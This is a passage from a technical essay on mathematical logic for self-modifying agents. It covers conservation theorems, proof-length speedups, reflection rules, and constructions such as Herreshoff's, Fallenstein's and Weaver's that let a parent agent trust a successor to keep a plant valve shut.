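Simpson calls Friedman's theorem a partial realization of Hilbert's program, because much ordinary mathematics is provable in WKL0. His list includes the local existence of solutions to ordinary differential equations, the theorem that a continuous function on [0, 1] reaches a maximum, Brouwer's fixed point theorem and Gödel's completeness theorem. Engineers at a chemical plant describe heat and pressure with differential equations, so a successor could use such theorems while proving that the plant's control program answers every alarm. The claim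 that the program answers every alarm is a Π⁰₂ statement, so by Friedman's theorem it is also provable in PRA, without any infinite sets.

### Which theory proves the conservation theorem

A parent can use a conservation theorem only if the parent's base theory proves that theorem. The theorem is a Π⁰₂ statement: for every proof in S of a statement in the class, there is a proof of the same statement in T. The arguments above use infinite models, which PRA cannot describe. Simpson cites John Burgess's caution that a finitist reduction arguably needs a finitist proof of conservativity. Without one, a person who doubts infinite sets would have to rely on them to learn that they are dispensable.

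Finitist proofs of conservation exist for the main examples. Friedman's post *Finitist proofs of conservation* says that the model-theoretic proofs fit naturally into ACA or a slightly weaker theory, then reworks them in EFA*, which it shows to be the best possible system. EFA* is EFA plus the axiom that towers of exponentials exist at every height, which PRA can prove. Pakhomov's *Lévy–Montague reflection is Π¹₁-conservative over WKL0* (2026) lists four finitist proofs for WKL0. One, by Wilfried Sieg, is a primitive recursive procedure that turns any WKL0 proof of a Π⁰₂ statement into a PRA proof of it.

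Pakhomov's own theorem does not yet have such a proof. It concerns an axiom scheme under which, for any formula and any set X, there is a countable list of sets that includes X and gives the formula the same truth values as the universe of all sets does. Neither ACA0 nor the stronger Π¹₁-CA0 proves this scheme, yet adding it to WKL0 yields no new Π¹₁ theorems. Pakhomov's proof extends a model uncountably many times. He worked with Anthropic's language model Fable 5, which supplied the idea of using uncountable chains of models but could not work out the technical details of the main lemma by itself.

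Pakhomov could reduce the assumptions only to PRA plus the 1-consistency of full second-order arithmetic, and left open whether a finitist proof exists. An agent that reasons in PRA therefore can't yet rely on this theorem, although its designers can if they trust second-order arithmetic. Designers who know that an extension is harmless still have to find a proof that the agent can check.

### How much shorter proofs become

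If S is conservative over T, every relevant theorem of S has a proof in T, but that proof may be far too long to write down. According to *Ramsey's theorem for pairs, collection, and proof size* (Kołodziejczyk, Wong and Yokoyama, 2020), in the prominent cases in arithmetic, typically either the proof in T is at most polynomially longer than the proof in S, or it can be longer by a tower of exponentials.

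| Extension | Conservative over | For which statements | Possible growth of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBG | ZFC | all statements about sets | tower of exponentials |
| ACA0 | PA | arithmetical | tower of exponentials |
| IΣ₁ | PRA | Π⁰₂ | tower of exponentials |
| RCA0 | IΣ₁ | arithmetical | polynomial |
| WKL0 | RCA0 | Π¹₁ | polynomial |
| WKL0 with Ramsey's theorem for pairs in two colours | RCA0 | includes all Π⁰₃ | polynomial |
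| WKL0 with Pakhomov's scheme | RCA0 | Π¹₁ | unknown |

*The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlák, 1998) explains the growth for NBG. The bounds use 2ₙ, an exponential tower of n twos, so 2₄ is 65,536 and 2₅ has nearly 20,000 digits. NBG can prove in about n² symbols that no ZFC proof of at most 2ₙ symbols ends in a contradiction. ZFC can prove this too, but needs at least (2ₙ)^ε symbols for some fixed ε > 0, by the lower bound on a theory's proofs of its own finite consistency.

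NBG's short proof uses a property of numbers defined with quantifiers over classes. NBG proves that 0 has the property, that n + 1 has it whenever n does, and that if n has it, ZFC has no contradiction of length n or less. NBG can't conclude that every number has the property, because its induction doesn't cover formulas with class quantifiers. If it could reach that conclusion, it would prove Con(ZFC). But by defining smaller and smaller collections of numbers that contain 0 and are closed under adding 1, it can quickly show that 2ₙ has the property for any particular n. Robert Solovay proved a matching upper bound. If NBG proves a statement about sets in n symbols, ZFC has a proof whose length is at most a tower of height proportional to √n.

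When the growth is polynomial and an efficient translator exists, the agent does not have to trust the conservation theorem. It can translate each proof from S into T and check the result, and a mistake in the translation would make the check fail. Jeremy Avigad's translation from WKL0 to RCA0 is polynomial, and so is the further step to IΣ₁, but the step from IΣ₁ to PRA is not. So although IΣ₁ and PRA prove the same Π⁰₂ statements, a designer whose agent will receive proofs in WKL0 has a practical reason to choose IΣ₁ as its base theory.

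How much longer proofs become without the added axiom depends on the weaker theory as well as on the axiom. Kołodziejczyk, Wong and Yokoyama found that Ramsey's theorem for pairs shortens proofs only polynomially over RCA0 but shortens some by a tower of exponentials over RCA0*, which has less induction. By contrast, *A non-speedup result for the chain-antichain principle over a weak base theory* (2025) finds no such speedup over RCA0* for the related principle that every infinite partial order contains an infinite chain or an infinite set of incomparable elements. *Largeness notions and polytime translation for ∀Σ⁰₃-consequences of RT²₂* (2026) extends the polynomial translation for Ramsey's theorem to more complex statements, provided the weaker theory also includes the Σ⁰₂ collection axiom.

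Proof lengths can differ even between two sets of axioms with the same theorems. *Speedup for Presburger Arithmetic* (Daoud and Pakhomov, 2025) compares two axiomatizations of the arithmetic of addition. One uses induction, and the other has a separate axiom for each prime p, stating that every number leaves a remainder from 0 to p − 1 when divided by p. Induction makes the proofs of some theorems roughly doubly exponentially shorter.

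Extensions that prove something new can shorten old proofs even more. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed that if T contains Robinson arithmetic and doesn't prove a statement B, no computable function bounds how much adding B can shorten proofs. Suppose such a function existed. For any statement C, "B or C" has a very short proof in T + B. The function would then limit the length of T's shortest proof of "B or C", if T has one, so an algorithm could find out whether T proves it by checking every proof up to that length. T proves "B or C" exactly when T + ¬B proves C, so the algorithm would decide which statements T + ¬B proves. No algorithm can do this for a consistent theory that contains Robinson arithmetic.

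If S is a conservative extension of T, there is a computable bound on how much longer proofs in T need to be than proofs in S. For each n, one can list the proofs in S of at most n symbols, search for a proof in T of each conclusion in T's language, and take the length of the longest proof found. Each search ends because S is conservative over T. Adding Con(PA) to PA therefore shortens some proofs of PA's theorems by more than ACA0 can.

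### Truth predicates

Tarski's theorem prevents PA from defining truth for its own language, but a designer can add a new predicate, True, and give it axioms. Enayat, Łełyk and Wcisło (2019), in *Truth and Feasible Reducibility*, study the standard compositional axioms:

- An equation between terms without variables is true exactly when its two sides have the same value.
- ¬A is true exactly when A is not true.
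- "A and B" is true exactly when A is true and B is true.
- "For every x, A(x)" is true exactly when A(n) is true for every number n.

Each axiom covers all arithmetical sentences at once. Stanisław Krajewski, Henryk Kotlarski and Alistair Lachlan proved that adding these axioms to PA is conservative, as long as PA's induction scheme does not extend to formulas that contain True.

A weaker set of axioms for truth adds no new arithmetical theorems to PA. It has a separate axiom for each arithmetical formula A(x), which states that, for every number n, A(n) is true exactly when A(n) holds. A single proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, and PA can define truth for any finite list of formulas. Replacing True with that definition turns the proof of an arithmetical theorem into a proof in PA. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* traces this argument back to Tarski. The argument doesn't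 work for the compositional axioms, which cover infinitely many formulas at once.

The new predicate lets us state PA's soundness in one sentence: for every A, if PA proves A, then A is true. Adding this sentence is not conservative, because it implies Con(PA). If PA proved 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 would be true, which contradicts the axiom for equations.

ZF proves, by induction on the length of proofs, that all of PA's theorems are true. The conservative theory can't use this argument because it lacks induction for formulas containing True. *Conservativity for theories of compositional truth via cut elimination* (2013) notes that allowing such induction even for formulas with only bounded quantifiers is enough to prove that all of PA's theorems are true. An agent can add to the conservative theory the axiom that every induction axiom of PA is true without gaining any new theorems about numbers,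 but it gains Con(PA) once it accepts that all of PA's theorems are true.

Enayat and colleagues prove that the compositional axioms shorten PA's proofs at most polynomially, and they give a polynomial-time translation back into PA. The reduction can be a tower of exponentials if the designer also adds the axiom about PA's induction axioms, or starts from a theory with finitely many axioms. A fragment of PRA proves the conservation theorem, so a parent that reasons in PA can use it. The parent can then build a successor whose language can express "everything PA proves is true", but neither can prove that sentence.

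### Conservativity as a test for successors

Suppose the parent reasons in PA and wants a successor that reasons in ACA0. PA proves the conservation theorem, so the parent can prove:

For every script c, if ACA0 proves Safe(c), then PA proves Safe(c).

To install the successor, the parent still has to get from "PA proves Safe(c)" to "Safe(c)", which is the same step it could not take for a successor in PA. Conservativity makes a successor in ACA0 as trustworthy as an exact copy of the parent, but the parent can't prove that a copy is trustworthy either.

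The test is more useful when the parent already trusts a weaker theory. A parent in PA + Con(PA) can prove that PA is consistent, and therefore that ACA0 is, so it can trust a successor in either theory to keep the valve shut. IΣ₂ proves that every Π⁰₂ theorem of IΣ₁ is true. Since WKL0 has the same arithmetical theorems as IΣ₁, a parent in IΣ₂ can trust a successor in WKL0 about both the valve and the alarms. This successor can reason about continuous functions, which the parent's language cannot express, but trusting it requires no stronger reflection principle than trusting a successor in IΣ₁.

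The class of statements has to match the goal. PA + ¬Con(PA) is Π⁰₁-conservative over PA, although it proves a falsehood:

1. Suppose PA + ¬Con(PA) proves a Π⁰₁ statement P. Then PA + ¬P proves Con(PA).
2. ¬P is a Σ⁰₁ statement, so if it is true, PA proves it. PA + ¬P can carry out this reasoning, and concludes that adding ¬P to PA gives no new theorems.
3. So PA + ¬P proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, which means that PA proves P.

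A successor in PA + ¬Con(PA) would therefore be as reliable about the valve as one in PA, but it would wrongly expect a siren to sound eventually. For goals that require something to happen, the parent should ask for conservativity over Σ⁰₁ or Π⁰₂ statements.

### A rule in place of an axiom

A weaker option than the local reflection axioms, □A → A, is a rule: once T has proved □A for some particular A, the agent may conclude A. Rohit Parikh studied this rule in 1971. Visser and Zoethout (2018), in *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle*, show that it adds no theorems if T is sound for Σ⁰₁ statements. The argument is short:

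1. Suppose T proves □A. This is the Σ⁰₁ statement that some number encodes a proof of A in T.
2. T is sound for such statements, so there really is such a number, and T proves A without the rule.
3. Everything the first use of the rule yields is therefore already a theorem of T. The same reasoning applies to the second use, and so on through the whole proof.

Consistency alone is not enough. The theory PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, but it proves that it proves 0 = 1, so adding the rule would make it inconsistent.

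Replacing an axiom with a rule can preserve the important theorems in other cases too. *The Reduction Property Revisited* (2019) compares a reflection axiom with a related rule that lets one infer, from a proved statement B, a form of the claim that B is consistent with the theory. Over EFA, the axiom gives IΣ₁ and the rule gives PRA. Parsons's theorem that IΣ₁ and PRA prove the same Π⁰₂ statements is a special case of this comparison.

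Parikh's rule can shorten proofs enormously. T can prove "T proves Con(T, m)" by considering two cases. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, and if it is consistent, it can prove Con(T, m) by checking every proof of at most m symbols. For a particular m, the length of this two-case proof is proportional to the number of digits in m. Without the rule, a proof of Con(T, m) in T needs at least m^ε symbols. Pudlák shows that the saving can exceed any function that T proves total.

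This shortens the proof a parent needs in order to trust a successor for a limited time. Without the rule, trusting a successor that runs for ten years takes a proof of Con(T, m) that would fill hundreds of gigabytes. With the rule, the part of the proof that depends on m takes a few lines. Consistency of T is enough to make this use of the rule safe, because Con(T, m) is then true and T proves it. The shortening applies to a successor that gives ordinary proofs in T. If the successor also used the rule, the parent would need to prove the finite consistency of T with the rule, and the lower bound on the length of a theory's proofs of its own finite consistency should apply to that system as well.

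The rule also makes conservation theorems usable when translation is infeasible. Suppose an adviser that reasons in NBG sends a proof of Safe(c) to an agent that reasons in ZFC. The agent checks the proof and uses the conservation theorem to prove in ZFC that ZFC proves Safe(c). The rule then lets the agent conclude Safe(c) without anyone writing out the ZFC proof, which might be longer than the NBG proof by a tower of exponentials. The proof checker Milawa uses a reflection rule for a similar purpose, to accept the results of more powerful checkers.

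But the agent already has the adviser's proof when it applies the rule, whereas a parent that hands over control has to approve proofs that nobody has found yet. The parent knows that if the successor runs c, then T proves Safe(c), but the rule requires "T proves Safe(c)" as an unconditional theorem. Allowing the rule under an assumption would turn it back into the axiom, because the agent could assume □A, conclude A, and so obtain □A → A for every A.

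A version of the rule that covers all scripts at once would also add theorems. It would infer "for every x, A(x)" from "for every x, T proves A(x)". T already proves that for every m, T proves Con(T, m), so this version would immediately give Con(T). Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ask for this inference, which they call reflectively coherent quantified belief, and Weaver's assertibility predicate is one attempt to supply something like it.

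Even the original rule fails the test for successors. A parent in T can't prove that a successor which uses T with the rule is consistent if T is. Visser and Zoethout's argument, applied to this parent, runs:

1. Suppose T proves "if T with the rule is inconsistent, then T is inconsistent".
2. If T proves □(0 = 1), then T with the rule proves 0 = 1. T can verify this, so with step 1 it proves □□(0 = 1) → □(0 = 1).
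3. By Löb's theorem, T proves □(0 = 1). If T is sound for Σ⁰₁ statements, it really does prove 0 = 1, which is impossible.

Designers who believe that T is sound for Σ⁰₁ statements can therefore build the rule into the first agent, but that agent can't use a conservation theorem to justify giving the rule to the next agent.

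## Constructions that keep successors at the same strength

Conservative extensions and Parikh's rule help an agent with its own reasoning, but neither lets a parent install a successor as strong as itself. Several logicians and AI researchers have designed theories for that purpose. Löb's theorem applies to every theory that contains PA, so designers have to check what each one requires the agent to believe or give up.

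### A ladder with no bottom

The ladder T, T+1, T+2 and so on limits a chain of successors because it has a lowest rung. The obvious remedy is a sequence that goes down forever. Let P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on be theories where each Pₙ is PA plus uniform reflection for Pₙ₊₁. An agent using P₀ could install one using P₁, which could install one using P₂, and no agent would reason in anything weaker than PA. As with the ladder, the diagonal lemma permits this circular definition. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reports a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that such definitions pick out exactly one sequence.

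Unfortunately, these theories are all inconsistent. PA can prove "for every n, Pₙ proves Con(Pₙ₊₁)" from the definition alone, and Löb's theorem does the rest:

1. Let A be the statement "every Pₙ is inconsistent".
2. Suppose PA proves A. Then for each n, PA proves that Pₙ₊₁ is inconsistent, and so does Pₙ, which contains PA.
3. Pₙ also proves Con(Pₙ₊₁), so Pₙ is inconsistent. This holds for every n, so A is true.
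4. PA can carry out steps 2 and 3, so it proves □A → A. By Löb's theorem it proves A, and what PA proves is true.

Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay each found the general theorem, which answers a question of Haim Gaifman's. Łełyk and Walsh state it in two halves:

- There is a computable sequence of sound theories extending PA in which each Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁).
- No program can list a sequence of consistent theories extending PA for which PA proves "for every n, Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁)". (Each theory's own axioms must also be listable by a program.)

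So an endless chain can exist, but only if PA cannot prove in one go that every link holds.

### Herreshoff's conditional trust

Marcello Herreshoff's construction, which he and Yudkowsky published in their 2013 paper on tiling agents, meets this condition by making trust depend on a test. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF". The theory T-n consists of PA and one axiom for each formula A(x):

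If ψ(n), then for every x, if T-(n+1) proves A(x), then A(x).

For any particular n, PA can prove or refute ψ(n), since this requires only checking n. If ZF is consistent, ψ(n) is always true, so T-n unconditionally proves uniform reflection for T-(n+1). But PA can't prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, because that statement is Con(ZF), so the second half of the theorem doesn't apply.

The proof that T-0 is consistent starts by supposing the opposite about ZF:

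1. Work in ZF and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest code of a proof of 0 = 1.
2. PA can check that ψ(n) is false, so the extra axioms of T-n have no effect and T-n proves the same theorems as PA.
3. T-(n−1) is then PA with one round of reflection, T-(n−2) has two rounds, and T-0 has n rounds. ZF proves that all such theories are consistent.
4. So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T-0 is consistent", and therefore also "if T-0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".
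5. If T-0 really were inconsistent, ZF could verify the contradiction and would then prove Con(ZF). By Gödel's second theorem, ZF would be inconsistent.

So T-0 is consistent if ZF is. T-0 proves Con(T-1), and a consistent theory's Π⁰₁ theorems are true, so T-1 is also consistent. The same argument applies to each later theory in the sequence. Łełyk and Walsh credit Albert Visser with a sequence of the same kind in 1988, and their version of his proof also uses a test for contradictions in ZF.

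A parent using T-0 can take step 3 of the tiling argument for a successor using T-1, whatever the goal, and the chain of successors never ends or drops below PA. But every theory in the sequence also proves that ZF is inconsistent:

1. Let Qₙ be T-n together with Con(ZF). Since Con(ZF) implies ψ(n), Qₙ proves reflection for T-(n+1), and PA can verify this for all n at once.
2. Suppose Qₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. Then T-(n+1) proves "ZF is inconsistent".
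3. By reflection, that statement is true, which contradicts Con(ZF). So Qₙ proves Con(Qₙ₊₁).
4. PA can verify step 3 for all n too, so by the same use of Löb's theorem as before, every Qₙ is inconsistent. T-n therefore refutes Con(ZF).

If ZF is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, T-0 proves a false Σ⁰₁ statement. An agent using T-0 can still be trusted to keep the valve shut, because the theory is consistent. But it would approve a siren that sounds only when a search finds a contradiction in ZF.

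### The procrastination paradox

The siren example depends on an odd script, but the same weakness appears in agents with a simple goal. The agent described earlier wants a button pressed at some point, and it presses the button itself because it can't prove in ZFC that an equally strong successor is trustworthy. Suppose a chain of agents has the same goal, and agent n uses T-n. Each agent searches for a proof that the button will be pressed at some point if it hands over without pressing. If it finds a proof within its time limit, it hands over, and otherwise it presses the button. Because T-n proves reflection for T-(n+1), agent n can complete the argument that the ZFC agent couldn't. It can prove that agent n+1 will either press the button or have proved that it will be pressed, so agent n can hand over.

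The proof is short for every n, so with a reasonable time limit every agent finds one and nobody ever presses the button. This is called the procrastination paradox. T-0 has proved the false statement "the button will be pressed", which gives a second proof that the theory is unsound. The agents notice nothing wrong because each believes that ψ(n) fails for some later n and that the trust will end there.

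The paradox arises only for goals with no deadline. Adding a deadline makes the button goal a Π⁰₁ statement, and a consistent theory can't prove a false Π⁰₁ statement. Paul Christiano's probabilistic form of reflection, in which a system assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, is also vulnerable to the paradox.

### How far a sound chain can go

A designer who wants an endless chain of true theories can weaken what each theory assumes about the next. Fallenstein describes a sequence that he and Christiano worked out at a workshop in December 2013. Each Uₙ consists of PA and the single axiom "if ψ(n), then Uₙ₊₁ is consistent". The proof that U₀ is consistent is nearly the same as the one for T-0. Since every Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, every added axiom is true, so all the theories are sound. The derivation of "ZF is inconsistent" fails at step 3, which needs reflection for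 a Σ⁰₁ statement, because Uₙ proves only that the next theory's Π⁰₁ theorems are true.

Each successor is slightly weaker than the theory before it, because Uₙ proves everything that Uₙ₊₁ proves and also proves Con(Uₙ₊₁). But the theories' proof-theoretic ordinals can't fall forever, so from some point on they are all equal. Fallenstein conjectured that every Uₙ has the same ordinal as PA. On the usual definition this is right, since adding true arithmetical axioms doesn't change the ordinal. The construction doesn't need set theory, because its test can look for contradictions in U₀ instead of ZF. The sequence is then consistent as long as PA, PA + Con(PA) and the later theories in that series are.

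For alarms that the controller must eventually answer, the parent needs the successor's theory to be 1-consistent. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* gives an endless chain of 1-consistent theories, each proving the next 1-consistent. The nth theory contains EFA and an axiom that makes two claims about some number p:

- p encodes a proof in IΣ₂ of a false Σ⁰₁ statement.
- Starting from EFA, one can add reflection for Π⁰₂ statements p − n times.

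No such p exists, because IΣ₂ is sound. But inside the theory, p acts as a number too large to reach by counting, and each successor is one step lower in a sequence of p steps. The axiom is false but implies no false Π⁰₂ statement, so the agent's claims about alarms remain correct.

A construction by Łełyk and Walsh avoids even this falsehood. Fix a sound theory S that proves more programs total than PA does. Let Vₙ consist of PA plus, if every Σ⁰₁ statement with a proof in S of code at most n is true, the axiom "Vₙ₊₁ is 1-consistent". For a suitable S, all the theories Vₙ are 1-consistent, so the added axioms are true and the theories are sound. A program can confirm the condition by searching until it finds an example for each of these Σ⁰₁ statements. But the search time grows faster than any function that S proves total, so later agents take impractically long to confirm that they may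 trust the next one. This delay prevents procrastination because V₀ is sound, so if it proves that the button will be pressed, some agent must run out of time and press it.

No such chain exists one level higher. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* proves that no program can list a sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. Łełyk and Walsh state the result for theories that extend BΣ₁, a weak fragment of PA. The proof uses Gödel's second theorem:

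1. Let D be the statement that some program lists a sequence of this kind, in which T₀ is 2-consistent and each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is 2-consistent. Suppose D is true.
2. Delete T₀ from the sequence. "Each remaining theory proves that the next is 2-consistent" has the form "for every n there is a proof", so it is a true Π⁰₂ statement.
3. Because T₀ is 2-consistent, it is consistent with this statement. T₀ also proves that T₁, which now heads the sequence, is 2-consistent. So T₀ is consistent with D.
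4. T₀ contains BΣ₁, so BΣ₁ + D is consistent. Steps 2 and 3 use only BΣ₁ + D, which therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, so D is false.

Step 3 would fail for 1-consistent theories, because a 1-consistent theory need not be consistent with every true Π⁰₂ statement. Herreshoff's sequence avoids the theorem in a less attractive way, because although T-n proves that T-(n+1) is 2-consistent, none of the theories is even 1-consistent.

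In the plant, a sound chain can therefore go on forever if each parent needs general trust in its successor's claims about the valve or the alarms, but it must end if that trust has to cover Σ⁰₂ claims such as "the heater setting eventually stops changing". Walsh uses results like these to help explain why natural theories show no infinite descent. The endless chains are either complicated to describe or contain unsound theories.

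Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov each asked whether a chain of 2-consistent theories becomes possible if no program has to list it. Łełyk and Walsh show that it does, and that the complexity of the description needed depends on its form. If a formula directly defines which axioms belong to which theory, a Π⁰₁ formula is enough. If the formula must instead specify a program that lists each theory's axioms, and each theory's proofs about the next must use that formula, a Π⁰₂ formula is enough but a Σ⁰₂ formula is not. These chains are of little use to an agent, which has to compute what theory its successor will use. For reflection on Π¹₁ statements, *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* rules out every endless chain of Π¹₁-sound theories over ACA0, including those that no program can list.

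### A horizon of unknown length

Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism" lets every agent use exactly the same theory. It adds to the language of PA a constant κ, which stands for some natural number that the axioms leave open. The new theory, PA_κ, has an extra axiom for each formula C(x):

For every x, if κ > 0 and PA_κ proves C(x), then C(x) holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

So if PA_κ proves "script x keeps the valve shut for κ steps", and κ is not 0, an agent may conclude that script x keeps it shut for κ − 1 steps. This differs from full reflection only in the lost step. The axioms are true whatever number κ stands for, as an induction shows:

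1. If κ is 0, the extra axioms say nothing, and the axioms of PA are true.
2. Suppose that all the axioms are true when κ is n. Then every theorem of PA_κ is true when κ is n.
3. Now let κ be n + 1, and suppose PA_κ proves C. By step 2, C is true with n in place of κ.
4. Since κ − 1 is n, this is exactly what the axiom for C asserts. So the axioms are true when κ is n + 1.

Suppose each agent acts only on proofs that the valve will stay shut for the next κ steps. The parent is considering installing an exact copy of itself, which takes one step. The parent proves from the copy's code that PA_κ proves every script the copy runs is safe for κ steps. If κ > 0, each script is then safe for κ − 1 steps, and the installation step brings the total to κ. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The parent can therefore install its copy, which can install another, and so on. Since the theorem holds for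 any κ, the valve stays shut for any number of steps, and so forever.

PA_κ is also conservative over PA, meaning it proves no new arithmetical statements, because any model of PA becomes a model of PA_κ if κ is interpreted as 0. All the extra strength comes from assumptions about κ, whose value is left unspecified. Adding κ > 0 gives reflection for PA, and adding κ ≥ n gives at least the nth rung of the reflection ladder.

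A drawback of this construction is that the agent reasons as though its goal covered only the next κ steps, with one step fewer for each successor. It can't prove that κ is more than 1, or that κ is less than a trillion. This does no harm while the agent acts only on proofs, since a proof has to hold for every value of κ. But an agent that weighs probabilities would have to assign them to the possible values of κ, and any such assignment puts nearly all the probability below some finite bound. The agent would then care very little about a valve that opens after that many steps.

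The method suits goals that forbid an event rather than require one. "The button is pressed within κ steps" is false when κ is 0, so PA_κ can't prove it even for an agent about to press the button. In a later variant, the agent can ask an oracle whether κ is greater than n, and the oracle always answers yes, so the goal need not mention κ. But no natural number fits all those answers, so the soundness proof no longer covers the agent's real situation, and the procrastination paradox returns. A transfinite version, which replaced κ with an ordinal, would have let an agent prove that its chain of successors is infinite, but it was later found to be erroneous.

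### A predicate for what may be asserted

Nik Weaver's approach in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* changes what counts as permission to act. He adds to a theory S, such as PA, a predicate W(A), meaning that the statement A is assertible, or has a perfect rational justification. Its axioms are:

- W(A or B) holds exactly when W(A) or W(B) holds, and likewise for "and".
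- W("for every n, A(n)") holds exactly when W(A(n)) holds for every n.
- If W(A(n)) holds for some n, then W("for some n, A(n)") holds.
- If W(A → B) and W(A) hold, then W(B) holds.
- Capture: A → W(A).
- The jump axiom: W holds of every axiom listed above, of every axiom of S and of the axioms of logic and induction.

The theory lacks both the converse of capture, W(A) → A, and the law of excluded middle for statements that contain W. The sentence L, which asserts "L is not assertible", shows why neither can be added safely. If L held, it would be assertible by capture, contradicting L, so the theory proves ¬L. If the theory also had W(L) → L, it could conclude from ¬L that L is not assertible, which is L itself, and so would prove a contradiction. If it instead had excluded middle for statements that contain W, it would prove W(0 = 1).

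The enlarged theory, S_W, proves that everything it proves is assertible. The argument goes through a proof line by line. The jump axiom covers lines that are axioms, capture covers the jump axiom itself, and the axiom for A → B covers each use of the rule that infers B from A and A → B. S_W also proves W(Con(S_W)), which says that the consistency of S_W is assertible. It proves "for every n, S_W proves that n is not a proof of 0 = 1", so each statement "n is not a proof of 0 = 1" is assertible, and the axiom for "for every n" combines these statements into Con(S_W).

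None of this contradicts Gödel's theorem, because the only new theorems S_W gains are about what is assertible. In any model of S, the new axioms are true if W holds of every sentence, so S_W proves no arithmetical statement that S doesn't. The same model shows that S_W can't prove that 0 = 1 is not assertible. However, Weaver shows that if S is sound, S_W never proves W(A), W(W(A)) or any longer series of this kind for a false arithmetical statement A. Consistency alone is not enough, since S_W proves W(0 = 1) when S is PA + ¬Con(PA).

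Weaver therefore lets W(A) justify any action that A would justify. An agent that knows an adviser has proved Safe(c) can conclude W(Safe(c)) and run script c without checking the proof. If it knows that each instance of a general claim is provable, it can act on the general claim. It can also act on "A, or A is provable" when it can't tell which half is true. Parikh's rule doesn't cover this last case, because it applies only when "A is provable" is a theorem by itself.

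Delegation is harder because each handover adds a W. If the successor acts on proofs of "if I do b, then W(G)", where G is the goal, the parent can prove only W(W(G)) about the result. Deriving W(G) from that would require the converse of capture, which the system lacks. The parent's standard must therefore allow one more W than its successor's, and any ordinary finite supply of W's would run out after finitely many generations. To avoid this, Weaver adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on without end. Agent i acts on proofs that its action leads to G with κᵢ W's in front. Natural numbers can satisfy any finite set of these axioms, so the whole set is consistent. But no natural numbers satisfy all of them, so the constants must be nonstandard. Weaver describes κ₁ informally as some unspecified, very large number.

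This licence is too generous, because the argument that ruled out the theories Pₙ applies to the constants. Write Bᵢ for "0 = 1" with κᵢ W's in front:

1. If the theory proves Bᵢ₊₁, then Bᵢ₊₁ is assertible, and "Bᵢ₊₁ is assertible" amounts to Bᵢ. The theory proves this for each i, and PA can verify that it does.
2. Let A be "for every i, the theory proves Bᵢ". If PA proves A, then for each i the theory proves that it proves Bᵢ₊₁, and by step 1 it proves Bᵢ. So A is true.
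3. PA can carry out step 2, so by Löb's theorem PA proves A, and the theory does prove B₁.
4. Anything follows from 0 = 1, so the theory also proves G with κ₁ W's in front, whatever G is.

Every action, including opening the valve, then meets the first agent's standard. Weaver assumes that his safety result carries over to the theory with constants. It may carry over for series of W's of ordinary finite length, but it can't hold for series of length κ₁. The predicate is therefore useful for acting on particular results but gives a parent no reason to hand over control.

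### Arithmetic that proves its own consistency

Dan Willard weakened arithmetic until Gödel's second theorem no longer applied. His theories include an axiom stating that no proof of 0 = 1 exists from the theory's axioms, including this one. Adding such an axiom to PA makes it inconsistent. Willard's theories stay consistent because they lack functions that make numbers grow quickly. They have operations such as subtraction and division, but they express multiplication only as a relation, "z is the product of x and y", and don't prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

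Products matter because they grow so fast. Starting from 2, n doublings give about 2ⁿ, but n squarings give 2^(2ⁿ). A proof with n steps takes at least n binary digits to write down, so its code is at least about 2ⁿ. With addition alone, a proof can't construct numbers much larger than its own code. Roughly, if p were the smallest code of a proof of a contradiction, that proof would concern only numbers below p, none of which codes such a proof. All the axioms would hold for those numbers, so the proof couldn't end in a contradiction. With multiplication, a short proof can construct numbers far larger than p, so this reasoning fails.

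How much arithmetic a theory must give up depends on which proofs its consistency axiom covers. If the axiom covers only proofs without lemmas, the theory can keep addition total, so that every two numbers have a sum. If it covers ordinary proofs, the theory must also stop proving that every number has a successor, by a result of Pavel Pudlák and Robert Solovay. Willard can still add all of PA's Π⁰₁ theorems in translated form, so the agent can prove that a particular script never opens the valve whenever PA can.

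Even so, a parent that proves its own consistency, Con(T), can't in general conclude that whatever T proves safe is safe. The usual argument for that step is that if a script opened the valve, the run could be written out as a proof in T. The code of that proof is much larger than the code of the run, and a theory without multiplication can't in general show that such a number exists. The agent also couldn't prove that a controller answers alarm x within 1,000 + x² steps, because it can't prove that x² exists for every x.

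### Belief without introspection

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, by Seth Ahrenbach, changes the laws of belief rather than those of arithmetic. Ahrenbach argues that any humanlike agent can think about self-referring sentences like the one in Löb's proof, so he gives up condition L3 instead, which logicians of belief call positive introspection: if an agent believes A, it believes that it believes A. The first of his two logics has these axioms, besides L1 and L2 for both knowledge and belief:

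- If the agent knows A, then A is true.
- The agent never believes both A and ¬A.
- If the agent knows A, it believes A.
- If the agent believes A, it does not believe that it doesn't know A.

The last axiom, "reasonable belief", requires as much self-confidence as the logic allows. If the agent instead believed that it knew everything it believed, positive introspection would follow, since it believes whatever it knows. The second logic replaces reasonable belief with a weaker condition, under which an agent that believes A does not know that it doesn't know A.

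Ahrenbach shows with a small model that Löb's theorem no longer follows. At world w, the agent considers only world v possible. At v, it also considers only v possible, and p is false there. So at v the agent doesn't believe p, which makes "if I believe p, then p" true. At w the agent therefore believes that conditional, but it doesn't believe p, although Löb's theorem would require it to.

Giving up L3 protects the belief operator from this derivation, but there is another paradox for knowledge. Let K be the sentence "the agent does not know K". If the agent knew K, then K would be true and the agent would not know it, so the agent does not know K. This conclusion is K itself, so K is provable, and by L1 the agent knows it. The contradiction requires only L1 and the axiom that known statements are true. It can't be seen in Ahrenbach's models, because no possible-worlds model in which knowledge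 implies truth can contain such a sentence.

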